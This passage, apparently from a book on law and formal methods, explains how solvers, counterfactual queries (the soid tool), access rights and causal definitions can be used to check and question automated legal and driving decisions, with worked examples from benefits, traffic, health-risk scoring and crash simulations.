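A household with three children and an income of $10,000 then pays $1,000. If the programmer had tested for children first, the household would pay $1,500. By choosing the order of two lines, the programmer has settled a legal question, perhaps without anyone noticing. In Catala, the same household triggers a conflict error, and a lawyer can work out which exception should prevail.

The CUTECat tool searches for such conflicts by combining symbolic execution with runs on actual values, so that each new test follows an untried path through the program. Applied to the Catala version of French housing benefits, it generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of processor time. These cases can expose gaps and conflicts, but a lawyer still has to compare the results with the law to find a mistranslation.

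France pays housing benefits to more than 5.5 million recipients, at a cost of about €18 billion a year. The agency that pays them, CNAF, has published its code, but it is written in COBOL, an old business language, and outside researchers found it unusable. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (*Règles, calcul et politique*, 2022) therefore wrote their own version from the legal texts. A lawyer and a programmer worked side by side for 50 hours, and legal research and other programming tasks took another 120. They turned 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code and combined the two in a 285-page document, so that readers can compare each provision with the code for it.

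The work exposed errors in the law as published. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of parameters was missing from an order. The researchers reported both problems, and the government corrected them in July 2022. Any program proved to match the earlier text would have used the wrong amount.

### Checking the reasons in a letter

People who receive a decision usually see only a letter. French law requires agencies to explain each algorithmic decision individually. But at a seminar Könighofer and colleagues reported on, Merigoux said that none of the government systems his team examined provides such an explanation. In interviews, frontline social workers trusted the housing benefit program completely, while more senior staff understood its principles but could not connect its behaviour to the law.

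Where an agency does give reasons, a solver can compare them with the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system that does this for CalFresh notices:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each provision of California's eligibility manual into a logical rule and keeps the citation.
2. The model translates the reasoning in the agency's notice into the same vocabulary.
3. Software extracts the facts of the case, such as income and household size, from the hearing record.
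4. An SMT solver determines whether the rules, the facts, the reasoning and the outcome can all be true together.

If the statements cannot all be true together, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a small set of statements that contradict one another. Ideally the set is minimal, so that dropping any one statement ends the contradiction. Suppose the county had approved the Target worker while citing his excessive income. The core would contain his income of $2,678.41, the income limit, the rule that anyone above the limit is ineligible, and the claim that he is eligible. The system then reports the manual section containing the rule. One contradiction can have several cores, so the reported section may not be the only provision at fault.

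The researchers tested the system on 50 hearing cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They ran each case with its real outcome, which the solver should accept, and with the outcome reversed, which it should reject. The solver was right in 90% of the student-status runs and all the others. It was less reliable at identifying the relevant provision. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named provisions, it scored from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

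This was an easy test, because a letter that cites excessive income and then approves the application contradicts itself. Real faulty notices are more likely to use the wrong figure or overlook an exception. In the Target worker's case, the system compared his income with the $2,082 limit for households that qualify by a broader route, rather than the ordinary limit of $1,354. His income exceeded both, but if it had been $1,800, the choice of limit would have determined the result.

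A satisfiable result also shows only that a decision is consistent with the rules given to the solver. The CalFresh rule makes anyone with income above the limit ineligible, but it does not require approving anyone below it. Refusing someone who earns $700 therefore does not contradict the rule, and a solver given no other rule would return satisfiable. To catch a wrongful refusal like the one in the Michigan toy example, the specification must also require approval of anyone who meets all the conditions. An investigator can test a refusal more strictly by giving the solver the same rules and facts with an approval instead. If that is also satisfiable, the stated reasons do not justify the refusal.

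Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that an unsatisfiable result does not show that the decision was wrong. A county might refuse someone whose savings are too high but mistakenly cite income in the letter. The explanation fails even though the person is ineligible. The failure still matters because applicants use the reasons in the letter to decide whether and how to appeal.

The check also depends on the language model's translation. One reason to use a solver is that language models tend to fill gaps. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that they often treated a conclusion as following from a legal text when the text left it open, whereas a solver more often returned "neutral". But the solver works only from the translation. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) gave OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, nine sections of US tax law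 that earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity, and asked it to write a program for each of 100 cases. 75 of the programs gave the correct answer, 15 gave a wrong one and 10 gave none. Newer models should do better, but a wrong program that runs without errors is hard to spot.

Adjusting the translation until it gives the expected answer is an unsafe remedy. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system for financial law that rewrites the constraints until the solver finds the intended violation. An investigator who worked this way would be assuming the conclusion. It would be better to follow the visa lottery's rule and commit to the specification before running it on the disputed case.

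### How far behind is far enough

Traffic law also combines rules and standards. A speed limit is a number, while "unreasonable rate of speed" calls for judgement. Germany's rule on following distance is somewhere in between. Drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly.

Suppose both cars travel at speed *v*, the driver or software behind takes *t* seconds to react, and the cars slow down at rates *b* (behind) and *a* (ahead). The car behind covers *vt* + *v*²/2*b* before it stops, and the car ahead covers *v*²/2*a*. If the car behind cannot brake harder than the one ahead, the gap must be at least

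*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*a*.

At 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, with a reaction time of one second, the answer depends heavily on the braking rates:

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| Car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², car behind at 6 m/s² | 49 m |
| Car ahead hits an obstacle and stops dead, car behind brakes at 6 m/s² | 105 m |

The word "brakes" suggests leaving out the last case, but the regulation gives no braking rates with which to choose between the other two.

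The duty also applies throughout the journey, so the specification needs temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A first version might require a gap of at least *d* whenever there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane. A careful driver would break this rule every time somebody cut in. The engineer therefore has to add an exception allowing a few seconds to restore the gap, and the number of seconds is another figure not in the law.

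A benefits system reads earnings as an exact number, but a car only estimates the gap. If its sensors can be wrong by two metres, a measured gap of 49 metres might really be 47. A specification about the measured gap is easier to prove, but the legal duty concerns the real gap. The proof therefore also needs an assumption about the largest possible sensor error.

The same German provision forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. A child in the road is clearly such a reason, but no list of reasons could be complete. An investigator could establish that the car braked hard and what its sensors had detected, and leave a court to decide whether the reason was compelling.

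### Who decides what the law means

The choice between 30 and 49 metres is a legal one, and the engineer who makes it has no authority to interpret the law. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, quoted in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), objects that law written as code ends up "collapsing the distance between legislator, executive and court". Normally a parliament enacts a text, an official applies it, and a court can later disagree with the official about what the text means. If the enacted rule is a program, running it settles what the rule means and applies the rule in one step.

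Often, no authoritative reading of the law exists to check a formula against. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that only courts can provide one, and only for provisions that come up in a dispute. It also cites an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into rules. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning.

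Rules that look different can still lead to the same decisions, so comparing their decisions is more informative than comparing their structure. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) took nine language-model translations of ten EU provisions and used a solver to list the cases on which any two disagreed. Similar structure did not predict similar decisions, and some of the disagreements matched real controversies in legal commentary. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the 2022 election data, and different deputies won seats depending on the reading.

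Defenders of formalisation can reply that any software that applies a law already interprets it, only less visibly. In the French housing benefit system, the application form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this makes the calculation easier. The form also simplifies family situations that might confuse applicants. *Rules, Computation and Politics* classifies such unnoticed choices by developers as imprecision, simplification or invisibilisation. The ministries that supervise CNAF cannot see its source code, and if CNAF tells them that it cannot implement a regulation, they rewrite the regulation. Robodebt's averaging was also an interpretation of the law, and it was used for years before a court rejected it. Writing a specification at least lets a lawyer find and dispute these choices. Some researchers on law as code have moved in the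 same direction. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from literal translation to deliberate strategies of interpretation.

The reply is convincing when a specification is used as evidence in a dispute, because the specification is then one party's claim about the law and a court can reject it. The reply is weaker for programmes that publish official code alongside legislation, as the OECD has advocated. Agencies would rely on that code in thousands of cases before a court considered any of them, and staff who already trust their software completely would have even less reason to question it.

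In a dispute, the investigator can also test more than one reading of the law. Korean lawyers disagree about whether firms that lost their protected status in March 2018 were entitled to a three-year grace period. Bae coded both readings and found that they gave different answers for 189 annual disclosures, of which 130 supported the reading without a grace period. The disclosures are evidence of what firms did, but they do not settle what the law means. An investigator can similarly report that a program broke the law on one reading and complied on the other, and leave the choice to the court. If both readings give the same result in the disputed case, the court does not have to choose between them.

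## Questioning the program after a harm

A specification works well when the dispute is whether a program broke a definite duty. After a car crash, the breach may be obvious, for instance if the car entered a junction without the right of way. A court may still need to know why the car did so, since the law usually punishes a deliberate collision more severely than a misjudgement. Lawyers find this out from a human driver by asking questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers.

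*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua et al., 2024) adapts this method to software. Its tool, soid, lets an investigator ask what a program did at a given moment, and what it might or would have done with different inputs. A solver derives each answer from the program's code, so the answer covers every scenario the question allows. The controller has to hand over the program and its logs, but nobody has to write a complete specification of good driving.

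### The query loop

An investigation with soid goes through these steps:

1. The investigator extracts the factual trace from the logs. This is the sequence of states the system went through when it made the decision.
2. The investigator picks the critical moment, such as the instant when the car released its brakes.
3. The investigator writes the inputs at that moment as constraints, with one equation for each input.
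4. For a counterfactual question, the investigator relaxes some of the equations, for example by letting another car's position take any value in a range.
5. The investigator states a behaviour, which is a condition on the program's decision, such as "the car moves".
6. soid executes the program symbolically from the critical moment, following only the paths that the constraints allow.
7. An SMT solver answers the question, often with an example.
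8. The investigator adds the answer to a list of facts, then asks another question or stops.

The software does only steps 6 and 7. The investigator also judges what the finished list implies about responsibility.

Questioning a program after a harm takes less computation than proving it correct before launch, because a proof has to cover every path through the program and usually only a few are possible at one logged moment. The toy income test from Michigan has four paths, but only one is possible for an applicant with a blank disability box and earnings of $4,000.

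### Factual, might and would queries

Let φ stand for the constraints on the inputs, Π for the formula that symbolic execution produces from the program, β for the behaviour, and F for the exact inputs in the log. The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "implies". soid supports three kinds of query:

| Query | Question | What the solver has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Did the program do β? | (φ ∧ Π) → β is true for all values |
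| Might | Does it do β in at least one other scenario that fits φ? | φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β is true for some values |
| Would | Does it do β in every other scenario that fits φ? | (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β is true for all values |

(The might formula in the paper is longer but equivalent.)

In a factual query, φ fixes every input at its logged value, so only one run is possible. The answer confirms that the program made the decision, for instance that the car moved because the program decided to move it and not because its brakes had failed.

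The toy income test shows what the other two add. Suppose the log records earnings of $4,000, a blank disability box and a federal finding of disability, and the program refused the application. An investigator could build up this list of facts:

| Question | What the investigator relaxes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the program refuse? | Nothing | Yes |
| Might it have approved with a different entry in the box? | The box | Yes, with the box ticked |
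| Would it still have refused without the federal finding? | The finding | Yes |
| Would it have refused at any other earnings from $3,261 to $6,585? | Earnings | Yes |

The refusal depended on the box, not on the federal finding. The last answer shows that the program also refuses an eligible person whose box is blank at 3,324 earnings figures besides the one in the complaint. The investigator could learn all of this without reading the code, because the questions are only about inputs and decisions.

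The term ¬F excludes the actual event from the counterfactual scenarios. Suppose the investigator asks whether the program might have refused with a different entry in the box. If the blank box still counted as a possibility, the solver would return yes, with the actual refusal as its example. With the blank box excluded, only the ticked box remains. The program approves in that case, so the correct answer is no.

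Because of this exclusion, an investigator who forgets to relax anything is left with no scenarios, and the formula for a "would" query is then true whatever the program does. The investigator could "prove" both that the program would have approved and that it would have refused. A simple safeguard is to check first that at least one scenario fits the constraints.

When a "might" query succeeds or a "would" query fails, the solver also returns a concrete scenario. This helps the investigator choose the next question, just as a witness's answer helps a lawyer.

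### What stays fixed

Counterfactual questions in soid must leave everything before the critical moment as the log recorded it. After that moment, the program's surroundings stay fixed at the values the investigator chose, and only the program's own calculation continues.

The surroundings have to stay fixed because soid has only one car's code and no model of the road or the other drivers. If the car had waited, the other driver might have braked, turned or driven on, and soid cannot determine which. It can establish what the car would have tried to do, but not whether the crash would still have happened. A party who wants to prove that the crash was avoidable also needs evidence about the other driver.

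The investigator also sets a time limit for the decision, because a program could run forever on new inputs. The limit guarantees that symbolic execution ends, so Turing's theorem is no obstacle. If the program does not reach a decision in time, Judson and colleagues count that against the program.

The investigator may change any input at the critical moment, even if the program could not have got from the previous logged state to the new one. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in a longer version of *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, compare this to waving a magic wand. Philosophers of counterfactuals often stress that the imagined situation should be similar to the real one. The researchers considered putting a numerical limit on the difference, but a good measure of similarity would be very hard to define, so they trust the investigator to choose sensible scenarios.

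An investigator can still ask the program a bad question. Suppose the software remembers where another car was over the past second. If the investigator moves that car but leaves the memory unchanged, the car appears to have jumped several metres in an instant, and the program's reaction may not be informative. An opposing expert should look for inconsistencies like this before accepting an answer.

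### Three cars and one crash

Judson and colleagues tested soid on a crash in a driving simulator. A blue car is waiting at a junction while a red car, which has the right of way, signals a right turn. The blue car enters the junction, the red car drives straight on, and they collide. The blue car is at fault, but its behaviour fits three explanations. It may have relied on the turn signal, as many careful human drivers do, disregarded the risk, or tried to cause a crash, perhaps as part of an insurance fraud.

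The researchers built three cars, one to match each account. All three run the same C code but use different models. The researchers trained the models with Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. The standard car is rewarded for speed and heavily penalised for crashing. The impatient car earns 2,000 points for finishing its journey and loses nothing for a collision. The pathological car earns 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing.

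Two questions should tell the cars apart. Could a different turn signal have kept the blue car still? If the blue car had arrived first and the red car had not been signalling a turn, would the blue car have waited in order to bait the red car into crossing in front of it? The researchers expected the answers to be yes and no for the standard car, no and no for the impatient car, and no and yes for the pathological car.

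The baiting question they actually ran was broader. It was whether the blue car would ever stay still if the red car could show any signal and take any position between 1.0 and 1.5 on one axis of the simulator (the red car had actually been at 1.376).

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | yes | yes | yes | 4.2 s | 1 |
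| Might it have stayed still with another turn signal? | yes | no | no | 7.7 to 7.8 s | 3 |
| Might it have stayed still with the red car elsewhere in the range, whatever its signal? | yes | no | yes | 139 to 280 s | 19 |

The turn signal distinguishes the standard car from the other two, and the range of positions distinguishes the impatient car from the pathological one. Each car has a different pair of answers, even though the standard car's second answer is yes and the researchers had expected no. The answer is yes because the broader question includes positions in which a careful car would also wait.

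A yes to the broader question does not establish baiting. The pathological car moves under every signal when the red car is in its real position, so a yes means that it stays still for some other position, which could be caution. The investigator should examine the scenario that the solver returns and then ask a narrower question, such as whether the blue car would have waited if the red car had been short of the junction with no turn signal. If the blue car waits when the way is clear and goes when a collision is likely, caution is a poor explanation.

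The researchers also knew how they had trained each car and used that knowledge to choose their questions. The experiment shows that good questions can distinguish three known types of behaviour, but it does not measure how often an investigator could classify an unfamiliar car. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents a method that automates some of the questioning. The method generates more counterfactual scenarios until its score for intention is reliable enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

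### What an answer costs

Each timing is an average of ten runs on a workstation with 64 GB of memory. In a factual query, symbolic execution of the program takes nearly all the time, and the solver takes only about four milliseconds.

Letting one position vary over a range made the query roughly 20 to 30 times slower, by the researchers' estimate, because the solver has to reproduce the computer's rounding exactly. If the program stores the position as an ordinary 64-bit number, the range from 1.0 to 1.5 contains more than two quadrillion values, and soid covers them all with 19 paths. Judson and colleagues concede that the slowdown may be a significant limitation in practice, because people would naturally ask about ranges in a learned system.

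Irrelevant details also slow the queries. The researchers put a third car outside the junction, where it had no effect on the decision. soid found no additional paths, but the time for the turn-signal query doubled to between 16 and 17 seconds. A real car tracks many more than three objects.

An investigator can ask "would the car always have moved?" or "might it ever have stayed still?" and learn the same thing, because answering one question answers the other. Judson and colleagues report that the two versions took almost the same time. This is true for the turn signals but less so for the positions, where analyzing the pathological car took 166 seconds for one version and 280 for the other. Most of that difference arose in symbolic execution, which is the same for both versions, so the wording probably had little to do with it.

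Five minutes matters little in a court case that lasts months. But the analysis could take much longer if an investigator wants to let several inputs vary at once, because letting just one position vary multiplied the number of paths by six.

### Pounds read as kilograms

soid examines the whole program, including the code that prepares data for a learned model. Judson and colleagues demonstrate why this matters with a program that rates people's health risk. It uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, which they trained on a well-known set of diabetes data. One of the tree's inputs is the body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. The program calculates the index from weight and height, but the data it receives are in pounds and inches.

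The logged weight in their example is 249.973 pounds. Take a height of 65 inches (this figure is invented):

| Calculation | Weight | Height | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in metric units | 113.4 kg | 1.651 m | 113.4 / 1.651² = 41.6 |
| As the program does it | 249.973 | 65 | 249.973 / 65² = 0.059 |

The program's figure is about 700 times too low for everyone, so the tree treats them all as impossibly thin. It rates this person as low risk when the right answer is high risk.

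An auditor who examined only the model would miss the fault, because the tree gives the correct answer when it receives the correct index. The program's arithmetic is also right for the metric inputs its programmer expected. The error appears only when the program reads from a database that uses other units. Many methods for generating counterfactual explanations analyse only the model, so they cannot detect this error.

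The researchers used soid to check whether any weight would have led to a high-risk rating, and after 4.0 seconds it found that one would. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues conclude in *soid*, a 2024 paper about the tool, that the missing conversion contributed to the wrong rating. The existence of such a weight does not establish this, because a correct program would also rate people as high risk at some weight. The size of the weight is much stronger evidence. If the tree's cut-off were an index of 30, a person 65 inches tall would have to weigh 126,750 pounds to reach it.

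Two further queries would give more direct evidence. The investigator could limit the weight to a realistic range, such as 80 to 700 pounds, and ask whether any weight in that range would have changed the rating. If the tree's cut-offs are realistic, none would. The investigator could then enter this person's weight and height in kilograms and metres and ask whether the program would have reported high risk. If so, that would show that the units alone account for the mistake.

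### When several systems are involved

The database and the program in the health example could easily belong to different organisations, and each could truthfully say that its part worked. This would be a technical version of Bovens's problem of many hands. Judson and colleagues use a second, more complicated crash to illustrate how counterfactual questions could help.

A pedestrian crosses against the signal, hidden from an approaching car by a turning truck. An automated system that manages the junction mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors later identify the pedestrian correctly, but by then it cannot stop in time. The investigator asks four questions:

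| Question | Junction system largely responsible | Car responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Did the warning lead the car to brake? | yes | no |
| Would a warning about a pedestrian have made it brake harder? | yes | no |
| Did it brake harder when its own sensors saw the pedestrian? | yes | yes |
| Would it have braked less hard if its sensors had also reported a cyclist? | no | no |

In the middle column, the car responded to warnings and braked only enough to avoid a cyclist, who would have moved out of its path sooner, so the wrong warning mattered. In the right-hand column, the car would hardly have reacted even to a correct warning, so the junction system's mistake made little difference.

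A factual query can confirm that the car braked after receiving the warning, but not that it braked because of the warning. To establish that, the investigator has to ask whether the car would have braked without it. The car's code also does not explain why the junction system mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist. The junction system's operator would have to provide that system's code and logs.

### What soid can and cannot examine

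Judson and colleagues write that a formal method is in one sense a better witness than a person, because "the human can lie, the car cannot". This holds only if the controller hands over the program that ran and an accurate log. A hash chain can expose later changes to the log. The program is harder to authenticate, and some carmakers have installed "defeat devices", software that recognises an emissions test and behaves differently on the road. Symbolic execution can follow the branch that leads to such a device, but only if the controller didn't remove it before handing over the code.

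The researchers' proof that soid answers correctly also assumes that symbolic execution represents the program exactly. If the symbolic execution tool has a bug, soid can return a wrong answer that appears to be proven.

soid works only on deterministic programs, which always make the same decision from the same inputs. For deliberate random choices, a recorded seed should be enough, because the investigator can treat it as one more input, but it does not help with rounding that varies with server traffic.

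The most serious restriction is that soid does not support deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of arithmetic and which much current software relies on. The cars in the experiments are simulated and use small learned models. Judson and colleagues suggest connecting soid to existing specialised verifiers for neural networks. A lender's decision tree or a benefits agency's eligibility rules are closer to what soid can handle today, provided that the code is in a suitable language. soid supports C and C++, although only C programs may use floating-point arithmetic. For other languages, somebody has to connect soid to a symbolic execution tool that produces output in a standard format.

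They also built a web interface for lawyers and regulators who cannot write formulas. The user moves a slider to the critical moment, changes the other cars through menus, and asks whether the car might or would have moved or stopped. The interface offers five driving programs, including a more defensive learned model that avoids the crash described above. It only covers driving, so a benefits tribunal would need its own. The user also still has to do the hardest work, which is to think of the possibility that a car was waiting to cause a crash before asking about it.

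### Asking before there is a lawsuit

Few people who lose a job or a loan to an automated decision have access to the code, the logs and an expert. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a right to ask a system counterfactual questions before any lawsuit begins. Lenders can already tell an applicant that an income $5,000 higher would have led to approval, but Stewart's proposal would let the applicant, rather than the lender, choose which fact to vary.

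Someone who receives an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to ask for access. The organisation would provide a test version of its system, to which the person could submit up to 50 altered applications. For each one, they would see a score, a confidence interval and a percentile, but nothing about the model's internals. The organisation would have to test the version that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour, much as courts can when a party destroys evidence.

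Any of four results would be grounds for an appeal:

- a change reverses the decision;
- it moves the applicant by more than 15 percentile points;
- it moves an applicant close to the cut-off by more than 5 points;
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The organisation would then have to justify the difference. Stewart presents the figures as starting points for regulators to adjust.

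In Stewart's invented example, an employer's software rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, with a score of 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. She tries four changes, one at a time:

| Original | Changed to | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated in 1991 | Graduated in 2011 | 0.71 |
| Maria Gonzalez | Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" | "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| "J2EE, SOAP" | "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 |

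The employer can object to these results, including the seemingly damning one for the graduation year. Nobody who graduated in 2011 has 25 years of experience by 2026, so the altered application contradicts itself. Spring Boot is a different technology from J2EE, and an employer may legitimately prefer it. The new name changes both the apparent sex and the apparent ethnicity, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Maria could address most of these objections with better questions, for example by changing the graduation year and the length of experience together, or by changing only her first name. Stewart accepts that people will dispute whether two wordings are equivalent and leaves the question to whoever hears the appeal.

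The proposal and soid suit different situations:

| | soid | Stewart's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | An investigator, usually with expert help | The affected person or a representative |
| What they need | The code and the log | Access to a test version |
| What one query covers | A whole range of scenarios | One altered application |
| Systems it suits | Deterministic programs with small models | Any system that can be rerun |
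| Who runs the program | The investigator | The organisation |

Even a system containing a huge neural network is easy to run on an altered application, so Stewart's method can test systems that soid cannot analyse. But each answer holds for one application only. Even if fifty tests find no effect of a person's age, the system may still use it, whereas a "would" query in soid could prove that the system ignores age across a whole range of ages. Scores can also vary between identical runs. Stewart reports, from informal tests, differences of 2 to 5 percentile points for inputs with the same meaning. A careful tester would first resubmit the original application a few times to see how much its score varies without any changes.

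A few questions may be enough for a simple system. If Michigan ran the toy income test and offered such access, Kolosova could tick the disability box on a refused application and resubmit it. The approval would confirm her suspicion for that applicant. She could also find an unknown income limit between $0 and $20,000 in at most 15 tests by repeatedly halving the range.

The limit on tests is meant to stop applicants from working out how to cheat. Stewart notes that US civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords to detect discrimination, and that this did not lead to the cheating people feared. For fraud detection and national security, where an adversary would gain most from testing, licensed representatives would ask the questions. In more detailed rules, Stewart also suggests at most ten queries a month across all of a person's applications. This is hard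 to reconcile with 50 queries in a 30-day window, especially since the standard set of tests for protected characteristics would take 10 to 15 queries.

To support the case for access, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Access may not explain this gap, because lawyers tend to take on cases they can prove, and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. In addition, a single researcher classified all the cases. Stewart acknowledges both problems and does not claim that access caused the successes. The argument for a right of access is based on fairness, since a person without evidence loses before anyone has considered whether the decision was correct.

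Organisations could cheat too, by recognising the usual tests and giving them harmless answers while treating real applicants as before. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators, mandatory logs and penalties. An organisation that had committed to its rule before the decision could also attach a zero-knowledge proof to each test answer, showing that the answer came from that rule.

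## Establishing cause and intent

Knowing what a program did, and what it would have done with other inputs, does not settle who is liable. A claimant usually also has to show that the fault caused the harm, although some liability laws let a court presume this. The defendant's state of mind also matters in criminal cases and some civil ones. *SHAPE* (2023) notes, for example, that intent distinguishes murder from manslaughter.

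### Two faults, each sufficient

Courts commonly start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Counterfactual queries suit the but-for test well. In the toy income test, ticking the blank disability box reverses the refusal of an eligible applicant who earns $4,000 a month, so the blank box caused the refusal.

Suppose a payroll feed had also misreported her earnings as $14,000. With the box ticked but the earnings still wrong, her countable income would be (14,000 − 65) / 2 = $6,967.50, still far above the limit of $3,260. With the right earnings but the box still blank, the program would count all $4,000 and refuse her as before. Correcting either fault alone would not change the refusal, so neither passes the but-for test. The caseworker and the payroll company can each truthfully say that the state would have refused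 her anyway.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the standard example of a problem with the but-for test. An arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Under the test, neither the match nor the lightning counts as a cause of the fire.

### The Halpern-Pearl account

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. An investigator first describes the case with variables, and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. A candidate counts as a cause if it passes three checks:

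1. The candidate and the harm both happened.
2. Had the candidate been different, the harm would not have happened. For this check, the investigator may hold any other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the candidate passes the second check.

In the case with two faults, only the pair passes the second check, so the pair is the cause and each fault is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition also let the investigator change other variables, within limits. The investigator could correct the earnings first and then ask whether the box mattered, which makes each fault a cause on its own.

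Holding variables fixed helps when one cause acts before another can. Suppose a fraud filter rejects an application, which then never reaches a second filter that would also have rejected it. Under the but-for test, the first filter is not a cause, because the application would have been rejected anyway. But the second filter did not reject anything. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the first rejection, the application goes through, so the first rejection was the cause. This works only if the log records which filter rejected the application, not just the final refusal.

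The answer also depends on what the investigator puts in the model. In the original toy refusal, where only the blank box was at fault, the model could include both the box and the line of code that reads it instead of the federal finding. Changing either would have reversed the refusal, so both are causes. A software contractor's expert could treat the code as fixed background, leaving the caseworker's mistake as the only cause. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because it moves the argument to which model better describes the world, which lawyers argue about anyway. But it is an advantage only if each expert has to disclose what the model leaves out.

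Real cases often have many possible causes. *Law Proofing the Future* discusses the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona, where even a detailed investigation may not settle whether the cause was poor human oversight, inadequate sensor programming or wider flaws in the system. Under Halpern's definition, all three could be causes at once. A court then has to decide which of them matter legally, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that such decisions often rest on common sense.

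The definition also does not always match what the law requires. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | Cause by the but-for test | Cause by the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B | A and B |
| 80 kg | A | A |
| 50 kg | neither | A and B jointly |

At 80 kilograms, the law would typically call B a contributing cause as well. The earlier definitions also count B as a cause if A could have dumped less, such as 50 kilograms, but then B's liability depends on something A never did. Halpern leaves the right answer open and knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is correct.

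Lawyers may be more impressed by a result in *AUDITA* (2026), which traces harms in systems of several AI agents. Some tort scholars use the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. *AUDITA* shows that, in models where adding a contributing factor can never prevent the harm, a factor passes this test exactly when it is part of a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single factor is a cause is NP-complete, which puts it in the same difficulty class as the basic logical problems that solvers routinely handle.

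### Degrees of responsibility

A cause can matter more or less. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that is not a cause gets 0. (They use one of the earlier definitions, so each of two sufficient faults counts as a cause.)

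Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0. If one voter had switched, the candidate would still have won 10 to 1. If five others had switched, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and that one voter could have reversed the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6 to 5 in the first place, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In the refusal with two faults, correcting one fault changes the outcome only if the other is also corrected, so *k* is 1 and each fault has a degree of 1/2.

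A court could not use these degrees as shares to divide damages, because those of the six winning voters add up to 6, not 1. The degree also shrinks as the number of redundant causes grows, falling to 1/501 for each voter after a vote of 1,001 to 0. An organisation could exploit this by having many people approve a decision that needed only a few approvals.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If nobody knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In legal arguments, what someone should have known may count for more than what they did know. For a controller, that would include the results in its own test reports. Chockler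 and Halpern point out that neither measure takes account of intentions.

### Measuring intent from behaviour

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how far a system's behaviour looks intentional, based on the idea that someone who intends an outcome acts in ways that make it likely.

The investigator builds a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the surroundings, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. From any given moment, software called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the highest chance of a collision that any policy could produce, the lowest chance, and the chance under the car's own policy. Two measures follow:

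- The scope of agency is the highest chance minus the lowest. It measures how much the car's choices could matter.
- The intention quotient is (own chance − lowest) / (highest − lowest). It is 1 if the car did everything possible to bring about the collision and 0 if it did everything possible to avoid it.

Suppose the highest possible chance of a collision is 0.9, the lowest is 0.1 and the chance given the car's actual behavior is 0.8. The scope of agency is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8 and the intention quotient is (0.8 - 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875, so the car could have made a collision unlikely but instead made it nearly as likely as possible. If the three figures were 0.90, 0.85 and 0.89, the quotient would still be 0.8, but the scope would be only 0.05. A collision would then have been likely whatever the car did, so the quotient would mean little. For a sequence of moments, the method averages the scope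 and gives more weight to the quotients from moments when the scope was large.

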